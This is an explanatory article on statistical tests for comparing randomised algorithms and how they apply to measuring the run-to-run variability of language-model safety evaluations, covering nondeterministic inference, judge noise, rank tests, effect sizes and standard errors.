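# Statistical tests for comparing randomised algorithms, and their use in evaluating language-model safety results

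## Why two runs of a safety test can disagree

A randomised algorithm is a procedure that uses chance, so repeated runs on the same problem can give different results. Software engineers use many of them, such as programs that look for bugs by trying random inputs. Running two such programs once each reveals little about which is better, because the difference may be due to chance. The usual remedy is to run both many times and apply a statistical test, which measures how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if the two programs were equally good.

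Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are randomised algorithms too. Developers who claim that a new model is safer than an old one usually base the claim on a safety evaluation. They give each model the same fixed set of test inputs, called prompts, many of which request something harmful, and count how often the model complies. Repeating the evaluation on an unchanged model is likely to give a somewhat different count. The more the count varies between runs, the larger the gap between two models has to be before it suggests a real difference in safety.

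### From a prompt to a rate

For each prompt in an evaluation, such as a request for help with a break-in, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, and the process repeats until the response is complete. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, then labels the response safe or unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of responses. If an attacker is trying to get round the model's refusals, evaluators usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful goals that the attack achieved, according to the judge.

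The most visible source of chance is how the software picks each token, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the draw towards the more probable tokens, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one, a method known as greedy decoding. Evaluators often choose temperature zero because they believe it makes the test repeatable.

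Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

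Two runs of a safety test can disagree because computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number can give 0, whereas subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

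Accounts of this mechanism differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab objects that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gives results identical to the last bit, and that the changing batch size is what matters. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues seem compatible with either account, since they compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. They also recorded a case in which rounding changed the model's most likely next word. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two responses diverged from that word on, and benchmark scores also varied between runs. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all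 of the variation.

A rounding error changes a model's token probabilities more when the leading tokens are nearly tied. The model gives each token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose scores are *z*₁ and *z*₂, the first has probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)). A small error δ in the difference between the scores shifts *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. This shift is about 0.25δ when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01δ when *p* is 0.99, so the same error changes the probability about 25 times as much when the two tokens are tied.

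Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on four kinds of processor, 50 times per setting. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. Larger batches increased the variation, while the make of processor and the size of the model had little effect. This suggests that a model nearly certain to refuse a prompt will refuse it on any server, and that safety results should vary mainly on borderline prompts.

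### How often the safety label changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of this for safety, using 876 harmful prompts and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator) at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses with different labels.

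That headline figure mixes temperatures, whereas two runs of the same test would use the same one. With temperature held fixed, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts changed label across the five seeds at temperature 1, and 4.9% to 12.0% changed even at temperature zero. Larsen also found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label as most of the samples 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures probably overstate the agreement slightly, because the single response is itself one of the five that define the majority.

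A second study, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), found much less change at temperature zero. It varied the batch conditions for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In the others, the automatic scorer had, for example, mislabelled a reworded refusal. An extension to 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%. There, changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching did not consistently make models less safe.

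The models differ, but much of the gap between 5% to 12% in one study and well under 1% in the other probably comes from how the studies count changes. Larsen uses three labels and counts a prompt as unstable if any one of five responses gets a different label, so a shift from refusal to partial compliance counts as much as a shift to full compliance. Over all temperatures, merging the partial responses into one of the other two categories cut the average share of unstable prompts from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which category absorbed them. Also, no person checked the label changes. It seems safest to treat the larger figures as an upper bound on how often greedy decoding turns a real refusal into real compliance.

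Engineers can now remove the batching effect with "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This software made all 1,000 of the Feynman texts identical. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed label before, 22 changed again on standard software and none on the batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% when its widely used serving program runs this way. Such fixes still leave differences between types of processor, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

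A repeatable result may also be atypical. Above temperature zero, a fixed seed on a deterministic server reproduces the same random draw every time, and that draw may have been a lucky one. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw this with diffusion language models, which refine a passage in several steps instead of writing it token by token. Repeated runs with the same seed matched exactly. A new seed changed the answers on a test of everyday physical reasoning but not on a coding test.

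### Attackers and judges

Many safety evaluations use a language model to write the attacks, which adds another source of randomness. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) explains that an automated attacker searching for a prompt that works will take a different path with each seed and finish with a different best attack. Two evaluators who follow the same procedure may therefore test a model against attacks of unequal strength.

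In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), a model played a con artist against AI agents, and the researchers ran six combinations of model and scenario three times each. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across the three runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points, which the paper attributes to the attacker's dialogue alone. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The figures also seem to come from small test sets. Success rates of 10%, 10% and 20%, for example, would give one of the reported results, a mean of 13.3% with a standard deviation of 5.8, and the difference between 10% and 20% could be one success in ten tasks. Results from the full set of 320 tasks per model should vary considerably less between runs.

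The judge model can also label the same response differently from one run to the next. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) kept every prompt and response of a general (non-safety) benchmark fixed and ran the judge again. The overall score moved by only about a point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are stable. On a safety benchmark, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) found very little variation in average scores when a judge rescored the same outputs three times. Larsen checked individual labels on prompts whose five temperature-zero responses were character-for-character identical. The judge still gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Judge noise evidently depends on which model wrote the responses, so measuring it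 on one model's responses does not show how large it will be on another's.

### Seven successes against five

Because results vary by chance, a difference between two counts may not mean that one algorithm is better. Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand, software-engineering researchers whose guidance on randomised algorithms many in their field follow, open by asking whether algorithm A is better than algorithm B if A succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and B in 5 of 10.

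A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Here the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same probability of success. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for counts like these, fixes the total at 12 successes in 20 runs and calculates the probability of each possible split between A and B if the null hypothesis is true. An even split of six each has a probability of 0.35. Every other split is at least as uneven as the observed 7 against 5, so the p-value is their combined probability, 0.65 (Arcuri and Briand print 0.649). The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as far from it as the data observed. Two algorithms with the same probability of success would often differ by this much. With 70 successes in 100 runs against 50 in 100, the gap is still 20 percentage points, but the p-value is only about 0.006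 (0.0059 to four decimal places; Arcuri and Briand print 0.005).

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so it cannot be the probability that there is none. A p-value of 0.649 does not mean a 65% chance that A and B are equal, nor does 0.006 mean a 0.6% chance. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also assumes everything else in the statistical model, for example that the runs were independent and that nobody picked this result for publication because its p-value was small. Misreading a p-value as the probability of no difference is very common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this mistake among students,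 researchers and even teachers of statistics.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A Type I error is declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.05 threshold limits this to at most 5% of the studies in which the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is missing a difference that does exist. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. If A's true success rate is 70% and B's is 50%, Fisher's test with ten runs each has a power of only about 5%, so it would nearly always miss the difference. With 100 runs each, the power is close to 80%.

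Greenland and colleagues point out that even if two teams each run a study with 80% power and the difference is real, there is a 32% chance that only one finds a significant result. Readers would probably think the two studies conflict, though their results differ only by chance.

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if someone repeated the study. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent runs it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 14 points for 7 in 10 and under 5 points for 70 in 100. The standard error of the gap between A and B is about 21 points in the smaller study and 7 in the larger. Adding and subtracting roughly two standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In the larger study the interval for A's advantage runs from about 7 to 33 points.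 In the smaller one, where the approximation is crude, it runs from about −22 to +62. This interval is more informative than the p-value of 0.649 because it shows that ten runs can't rule out a large advantage for A or a sizeable one for B.

### Three questions behind one comparison

Fisher's test returns 0.649 whether the ten runs were ten responses to a single prompt or one response to each of ten prompts, but the two cases are quite different for a safety claim.

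Sampling ten responses to a prompt helps show whether a result would recur on the same prompts. More runs average out the randomness from the tokens, the server, the attacker and the judge, but no number of them can show whether the result would hold on new prompts. In Larsen's data, 112 of the 876 prompts concerned copyright, and 89.3% of those were unstable by the study's own threshold, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A different mix of prompts would have given a different level of stability for the same model. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* accounts for uncertainty from both the runs and the prompts by recomputing its results 10,000 times, each time randomly redrawing both the attacker runs and the 60 test items.

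More runs or more prompts cannot establish whether a label measures what it is supposed to measure. In Larsen's study, two judge models labelled the same Llama 3.1 8B responses, and the refusal rate was 83.1% under one judge and 79.3% under the other. Each figure is based on 17,520 responses, so random error explains little of the gap, which comes from the judges' different criteria for a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, fail because the attack success rates behind them do not measure the same thing.

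## The software-engineering guidance: many runs, rank tests and effect sizes

Software engineers used to compare randomised algorithms on very little evidence. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) reviewed 107 full-length papers from 2009, 16 of which used randomised algorithms. Half of the 16 relied on a single run, six had at least 30 runs, and five used a statistical test. None gave a standardised effect size, which expresses how large a difference is independently of the units of measurement. The longer 2014 version, *A hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms in software engineering*, extended the review to 246 papers, 54 of which used randomised algorithms. Among these, 27 had at least ten runs, 19 used statistical testing and one gave a standardised effect size.

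Many runs were not enough without a comparison against a simpler method. One award-winning paper ran a genetic algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty programs 100 times on each program, but did not compare it with anything simpler. The algorithm began with 40 random candidates, and Arcuri and Briand noticed that for half of the programs it had tried at most 41 on average before finding a repair. Plain random search would probably have done as well, since the evolution had barely started.

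They recommend running each algorithm many times on each artifact, their word for a test problem such as a program with a bug in it. If each run produces a number, researchers should compare the two sets of runs with the Mann–Whitney U test and measure the effect size with the Vargha–Delaney A12. If each run produces only a yes or a no, researchers should use Fisher's exact test and the odds ratio. In both cases, researchers should report the effect size and its uncertainty along with the p-value.

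The best argument for the recipe is that runs of a program are easy to repeat. A psychologist may struggle to recruit 40 volunteers, while a researcher with a search algorithm can often leave it running overnight and collect 1,000 independent results. With that much data, the researcher can use a test that makes few assumptions without losing much power, and a study too small to detect a real difference is hard to justify. A fixed recipe also makes it harder to try several tests and publish the one with the smallest p-value.

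### Means and ranks

The usual test for comparing two sets of numbers is the t-test, which divides the difference between their means by its standard error. It assumes that each group's results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and, in its original form, that both groups have equal variance. Results from randomised algorithms are often far from normal. Arcuri and Briand give the example of random testing, in which a program receives random inputs until one exposes a failure. Three searches might need 24, 2 and 274 inputs. Their mean is 100, which is not close to any of the three values.

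If each input has probability θ of exposing the failure, the chance that the search ends at the *k*th input is (1 − θ)^(*k*−1) × θ. This geometric distribution has a mean of 1/θ and a standard deviation of √(1 − θ)/θ, which is almost as large. When θ is 0.01, the mean is 100 inputs, but half of all searches finish within 69 and about one in 20 needs 300 or more. If an attacker resends a harmful request until a language model complies, the number of attempts follows the same distribution, provided that every attempt has the same chance of success.

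However, skewed results are a weaker objection to the t-test than they seem. The test mainly requires the means to be close to normally distributed, and the mean of many independent runs usually is, even when individual results are badly skewed. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (Gomes de Oliveira Neto, Torkar and colleagues, 2017) cites psychometric studies in which tests of this kind worked well on non-normal data, except when the tests were one-tailed or the groups had very different sizes. The objection is therefore strongest when there are few runs, which Arcuri and Briand advise against anyway.

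A better basis for choosing between the tests is what they compare. The t-test compares means, whereas the U test uses only the order of the results, and so compares how often one algorithm's results exceed the other's. Suppose algorithm A finds a bug in 10 minutes in nine runs out of ten but takes 1,000 minutes in the tenth, while B always takes 50 minutes. A is faster in 90% of comparisons, yet its mean is 109 minutes, more than twice B's. A is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one answer soon, but B costs less on average for someone who pays for every minute of computing.

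*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) warns against replacing the t-test with the U test without thought, because the U test doesn't support conclusions about the difference in means. It adds that the U test can need more data when the results are close to normal. In large samples, it needs only about 5% more. Losing the comparison of means matters more, and Arcuri and Briand's general preference for rank tests seems too strong when costs or harms add up over runs.

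### How the U test and A12 work

Arcuri and Briand work through a small example in which A's three runs give 42, 11 and 7 and B's three runs give 1, 20 and 5. The first step is to rank all six results from lowest to highest:

| Result | 1 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 20 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | B | B | A | A | B | A |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A's ranks add up to *R*₁ = 3 + 4 + 6 = 13. Each rank counts the result itself, any lower results from A and any lower results from B. With *m* runs of A and no ties, the counts that involve only A's results add up to 1 + 2 + … + *m*, or *m*(*m* + 1)/2. Subtracting this from *R*₁ gives the statistic *U*, the number of pairs, one result from each algorithm, in which A's is higher. Here *U* is 13 − 6 = 7. Counting the pairs directly also gives 7, because 42 exceeds all three of B's results, while 11 and 7 each exceed two.

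With *n* runs of B there are *m* × *n* possible pairs, so the share in which A is higher is

A12 = *U*/(*mn*) = (*R*₁/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2)/*n*.

In the example, A12 is (13/3 − 2)/3 = 7/9, or about 0.78. In these data, a randomly chosen run of A therefore has a 78% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run of B. Tied results share the average of their ranks, so each tied pair counts as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither algorithm tends to score higher. On the scale of Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, 7/9 becomes 2 × 7/9 − 1 = 5/9. A high A12 favours A only if high scores are good, so if the scores were numbers of unsafe responses, 0.78 would mean that A tended to do worse.

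The null hypothesis is that both sets of runs come from the same distribution. If so, all 20 ways of assigning three of the six ranks to A are equally likely. Four of them give a *U* of 7 or more, and another four are equally extreme in B's favour, so the p-value is 8/20 = 0.4. Even if all three of A's results had exceeded all three of B's, the p-value would have been 2/20 = 0.1. A U test on three runs per algorithm can therefore never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, and each algorithm needs at least four.

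This test is two-tailed, as Arcuri and Briand recommend, because it counts extreme results in both directions. A one-tailed test counts only results that favour A, so it halves the p-value when the difference goes the way the researcher hoped. It is a poor choice for a developer who hopes a new model is safer, because the model may be less safe.

An A12 from a few runs is very uncertain, so Arcuri and Briand recommend reporting a confidence interval with it. Researchers can get one by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of results from A's runs, putting each result back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for B and recalculates A12. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the A12 values gives an approximate confidence interval.

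Researchers who want to compare means rather than ranks can use a permutation test, which also avoids assuming a normal distribution. It obtains its p-value by reshuffling which results belong to which algorithm. In the example, the means are 20 and about 8.7, and 10 of the 20 possible groupings give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.5.

Researchers who study fuzzing, which means running programs on random inputs to find security flaws, disagree about which test to use. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) follows Arcuri and Briand in recommending the U test. It names permutation and bootstrap tests as viable alternatives but finds it unclear whether they are better or worse. *SoK* (2024), a later review of the field, recommends those tests instead. It also asks researchers to do at least ten runs or to calculate beforehand how many the test will need.

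### Yes-or-no results and unfinished runs

Many experiments record only whether a run succeeded. For these, the recipe is Fisher's exact test, with the odds ratio as the effect size. If A succeeds in *a* of *n* runs and B in *b* of *n*, the odds ratio is

[*a*/(*n* − *a*)] / [*b*/(*n* − *b*)].

The odds ratio for 7 successes in 10 against 5 in 10 is (7/3)/(5/5), or 2.33. It is also 2.33 for 70 in 100 against 50 in 100, although the p-value is far smaller. The extra runs strengthen the evidence without changing the estimated size of the difference, so a reader needs both numbers. When one of the four counts is zero, the odds ratio may be zero or undefined, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to all four. A12 also works on yes-or-no results, where it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two success rates.

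Some numerical results become yes-or-no results because the experimenter has to stop. If a search has found nothing after an hour, we know only that it would have taken longer than an hour. Statisticians call such data censored. Leaving out the unfinished runs can be badly misleading. For example, two automated attackers might each get ten runs of up to 100 attempts against the same model. The first succeeds in nine runs, after 40 attempts on average, and the second succeeds in two, after ten on average. Counting only the successful runs makes the second attacker look four times as fast, though it usually fails.

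Arcuri and Briand recommend comparing how many runs succeeded within the limit. For nine successes against two, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) makes the same division in its framework for comparing fuzzers, using a U test for the time needed to find a bug and treating whether a fuzzer found the bug before time ran out as a yes-or-no result. Fisher's test doesn't take into account how quickly runs succeed, so an attacker that always succeeds on the 90th attempt scores the same as one that always succeeds on the fifth. If both attackers had the same limit, a U test can keep some of this information by ranking every unfinished run as tied for last.

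Both versions depend on the chosen limit. An attacker that starts slowly may lose at 100 attempts and win at 1,000, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its limit.

### How many runs

Arcuri and Briand recommend 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each artifact where possible. When there are many artifacts and each run takes a lot of computing time, they accept fewer, but at least ten. With ten runs per algorithm, A12 has to reach 0.77 for the U test to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 30 runs about 0.65 is enough, and with 1,000 runs about 0.53. A researcher with ten runs can therefore reliably detect only very large differences.

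Arcuri and Briand expect that p-values below 0.05 should not be hard to obtain for randomised algorithms, and they say studies should concentrate on whether the advantage is large enough to matter. This is necessary with very large samples, which can make a tiny difference statistically significant. If algorithm A succeeds in 51% of runs and algorithm B in 50%, the p-value is about 0.65 with 1,000 runs each and less than 0.0001 with 100,000 runs each. The odds ratio is 1.04 in both cases, an advantage too small to make most people switch algorithms.

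Even a large experiment can be inconclusive. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports some comparisons in which thirty 24-hour trials did not produce a significant difference. It also found that 17 of the 32 fuzzing papers it examined did not give the number of trials. When one of those papers reports no difference, readers cannot tell whether the fuzzers performed similarly or the experiment was too small.

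### Several artifacts and one verdict

A comparison on one artifact shows which algorithm is better on that artifact. Researchers need several artifacts to draw a more general conclusion, and artifacts often differ from one another far more than the algorithms do. Arcuri and Briand give an example in which a U test that ignores which results came from the same artifact gives a p-value of 0.699, while a paired test on the same numbers gives 0.035.

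The following invented figures produce these two p-values. Suppose that, over many runs, model B gives unsafe responses to six prompts 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% of the time. For model A the rates are 11, 21, 32, 42, 53 and 64%. A is worse on every prompt, but only by one to four percentage points, while each model's rates differ by about ten points from one prompt to the next. The U test pools the 12 rates and compares each of A's with each of B's. A's rate is higher in 21 of the 36 pairs, which gives an A12 of 0.58. With so few rates, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and the p-value is 0.699.

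The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired counterpart of the U test, ranks the differences between the two models on each prompt by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks that favour each model. Here all six differences favour the same model. If the models were equally safe, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, and all six would favour the same model with probability 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. The large-sample approximation common in statistical software gives 0.035.

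Pairing removes the variation between prompts from the comparison, so it can reveal a difference that pooling hides. Each prompt also becomes a single observation, so the six prompts in this example give a sample size of six, however many times the evaluator runs each one.

Averaging effect sizes over artifacts can also hide poor performance on one of them. Arcuri and Briand imagine five artifacts on which A12 is 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is exactly 0.5, the value for two equally good algorithms, even though A is modestly better on four artifacts and much worse on the fifth. If higher scores meant safer behaviour and the artifacts were kinds of harmful request, a developer who published only the average would conceal a serious weakness on one kind. The individual effect sizes need to appear next to any average.

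### Applying the recipe to language models

In a safety evaluation, the model corresponds to the algorithm and the prompt to the artifact. A run is one sampled response to one prompt, and the measure is usually the judge's label. Under this guidance, an evaluator would sample many responses to each prompt from both models and compare the models prompt by prompt before drawing a general conclusion.

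Comparing two models on the 876 prompts of Larsen's study would take 1,752,000 responses at 1,000 per prompt, and a judge would have to label each one. At ten per prompt, it would take 17,520. Only the lower figure is realistic for most evaluators, and it fits Arcuri and Briand's allowance for studies with many artifacts.

The U test, which the recipe prefers, is better suited to safety measurements with many possible values, such as the number of attempts an attacker needs or a severity score. Most published safety results come from labels with two values, and following the recipe for a single prompt then means using Fisher's test.

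Arcuri and Briand did not design their guidance for evaluating language models, and their review excluded machine-learning algorithms because these need a different kind of analysis. Evaluating a learning algorithm usually means training it repeatedly on different portions of a data set, and results from overlapping portions are not independent. Sampling responses from a trained language model is more like rerunning a search algorithm with a new random seed, so the exclusion seems to matter little there. It matters more for claims about a training method, because a thousand responses from one trained model do not show how much safety would vary if the developer trained the model again.

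### How software engineers received it

The International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) later named Arcuri and Briand's 2011 paper the most influential from that year's conference, and ICSE's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2021) lists the award lecture they gave that May. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) applies their advice unchanged to systems that detect attacks, and describes the effect size as the part that researchers most often leave out. It also credits Arcuri and Briand with advising a correction for multiple comparisons, although they do not generally recommend one.

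Practice has changed more slowly than the citations suggest. Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues searched 5,196 papers from five software-engineering journals, published between 2001 and 2015, with a program that detects the names of statistical methods. Tests that do not assume a particular distribution became more common after 2011 and appeared in 504 papers, including 202 that used the U test or a variation of it. Tests that do assume one, such as the t-test, still appeared in 1,171. These counts are rough because the program made errors. An early version counted phrases such as "unit tests" as t-tests, and in one check nine of its ten matches were wrong, compared with one after corrections.

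*Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) cites the growing use of statistical tests and effect sizes as evidence that such guidelines have had a positive impact. That is plausible, but a rise after 2011 does not show how much Arcuri and Briand's paper contributed. The counts also cover software engineering in general, including experiments on people, which they did not write their advice for.

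### The trouble with p-values

Arcuri and Briand misinterpret the p-value. They write that it "denotes the probability of a Type I error" (a false alarm), and in places they treat it as the probability that there is no difference. *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Furia, Feldt and Torkar, 2018) quotes the definition and corrects it.

They illustrate the mistake with a program that checks other programs for a certain kind of error and gives the right verdict 99% of the time, whether or not the error is present. If only 1% of programs are free of the error, an all-clear will be right only half the time. How far to trust a verdict depends on how common error-free programs are, as well as on the checker's accuracy. In the same way, a p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence for a surprising claim than for one that was already likely.

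The mistake affects how readers should interpret a p-value but does not change the recipe. Arcuri and Briand put less weight on the 0.05 threshold than many of their followers do. They discuss a p-value of 0.06 and argue that an engineer who has to choose between two techniques of equal cost should take the one that performed better. This advice is sensible because the engineer has to choose one anyway. It does not apply to a developer who announces that a new model is safer, since the developer could instead say that the evaluation was inconclusive.

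### The Bayesian alternative

Furia and colleagues would go further and replace hypothesis tests with Bayesian analysis. This starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of a quantity is before the data arrive. The analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value, and rescales the result to give the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. From the posterior, a researcher can calculate the probability that A is better than B, or better by at least some useful amount.

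To show the benefits of Bayesian analysis, they reanalysed two published studies. One had compared how many bugs people fixed using automatically generated tests with how many they fixed using handwritten ones. The conventional analysis estimated an advantage of 0.651 bugs for the generated tests, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 1.311 and a p-value of 0.055. The Bayesian estimate was 0.659, with an interval from 0.011 to 1.332. Only the Bayesian interval excludes zero, and only narrowly, so a strict threshold leads to opposite conclusions from nearly identical results. The example therefore seems to support abandoning strict thresholds more than it supports adopting Bayesian analysis.

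The other study compared the speed of eight programming languages, which makes 28 pairs. Its methods were close to those Arcuri and Briand recommend. It used a signed-rank test over matching programming tasks, and the reanalysis added Cliff's delta. Without correction for the number of tests, 17 pairs differed significantly, compared with 15 after a mild correction and 7 after a strict one. The Bayesian analysis found a difference in 18, 19 or 22 pairs, depending on the prior. Furia and colleagues see drawing more conclusions from the same data as a distinct advantage.

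The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian analysis, which used more data. It found the 22 pairs using a prior that Furia and colleagues built from a separate collection of speed measurements. For the languages F# and Ruby, the original measurements gave a p-value of 0.695 and showed no clear difference under either neutral prior, but with the informed prior F# was almost certainly much faster. Furia and colleagues accept that the original data on this pair are inadequate. The thresholds also differed. Furia and colleagues counted a pair as different if 95% of the posterior lay on one side of zero, whereas a two-tailed test at 0.05 corresponds to roughly 97.5%.

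Their own experience since then also suggests modest gains. In *All About That Bayes*, an interview from November 2026 (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026), Feldt said their papers had rarely found a big difference between the two kinds of analysis. Torkar agreed that the answers are much the same when samples are large and designs are simple. The experiment Arcuri and Briand recommend fits that description, with two algorithms and 1,000 runs on one artifact. Feldt now thinks persuading researchers to analyse causes properly is more important than converting them to Bayesian statistics.

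Bayesian analysis also takes more work. Furia and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher must build a model of how the data arose, and that no analysis can make up for a badly designed study. In the interview with Bogner and Verdecchia, Julian Frattini, who works with Torkar and Feldt, estimated that reporting a Bayesian analysis properly takes at least a page or two of a paper. Feldt guessed that at most about ten software-engineering laboratories actively use these methods.

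The objection is stronger when the data have several layers, such as repeated measurements of developers who work on different projects in different companies. A safety evaluation with several responses to each prompt, and prompts from several kinds of harm, has the same structure. Arcuri and Briand's method tests one artifact at a time or reduces each artifact to a single number before a paired test. A multilevel model can use all the responses at once and estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from the runs. Frattini told Bogner and Verdecchia that Bayesian methods very quickly outperform conventional ones on data like these. Feldt was more cautious, saying that conventional methods can also handle such data, but only when used by someone much more expert.

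## Treating the prompts as the sample: standard errors and paired differences

When an evaluation collects several responses to each of many prompts, one conventional analysis averages the responses to each prompt and then treats the prompts as the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this approach for language models. Miller, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, assumes that the evaluator drew the questions at random from an infinite, unseen population. The score on those questions then estimates the population average, and its standard error covers both the choice of questions and the randomness in the responses.

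Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that researchers want to know this wider average because it reflects an underlying skill. The same applies to safety, because users won't send a deployed model exactly the 400 requests in a test set, and its developer needs to know how it would respond to similar ones. Arcuri and Briand get the sample size for each artifact from repeated runs, whereas Miller uses the number of prompts. Repeated responses then only make each prompt's score more precise.

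Miller took the formulas from older experimental sciences, but few developers of language-model benchmarks used such methods. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held up to 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* prompts independently and samples *K* responses to each from one model. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a response to prompt *i* is unsafe, and let μ be the average of *p*ᵢ over the population of prompts. The evaluator sees only the share of the *K* responses that are unsafe. That share can differ from μ because *p*ᵢ itself may differ from μ, and because the *K* responses may by chance include more or fewer unsafe ones than expected.

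The first reason contributes *V*, the variance of the prompt-level rates across the population. For the second, a single response to prompt *i* has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the average of *K* responses has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*. Let *W* be the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all prompts. Luck in the responses averages out to zero on every prompt, whatever its rate, so the two contributions are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the total by *n*:

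Var(average) = (*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *V* is large when a model nearly always refuses some prompts and nearly always complies with others. *W* is large when there are many prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, and it is zero if the model's choice on each prompt never changes. Adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding responses per prompt reduces only the second.

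For example, a model might always refuse 80% of prompts and respond unsafely to each of the other 20% half the time. Its average unsafe-response rate is 10%, *W* is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and *V* is 0.04. With 400 prompts and one response to each, the standard error is √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Ten responses to each prompt lower it to 1.06 points. More responses per prompt cannot lower it below 1 point, because *V*/*n* depends only on the prompts.

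An evaluator can find the standard error without knowing *V* or *W*, by dividing the standard deviation of the *n* prompt averages by √*n*. A common mistake is to treat the 4,000 responses in the example as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.47 points, less than half the correct figure.

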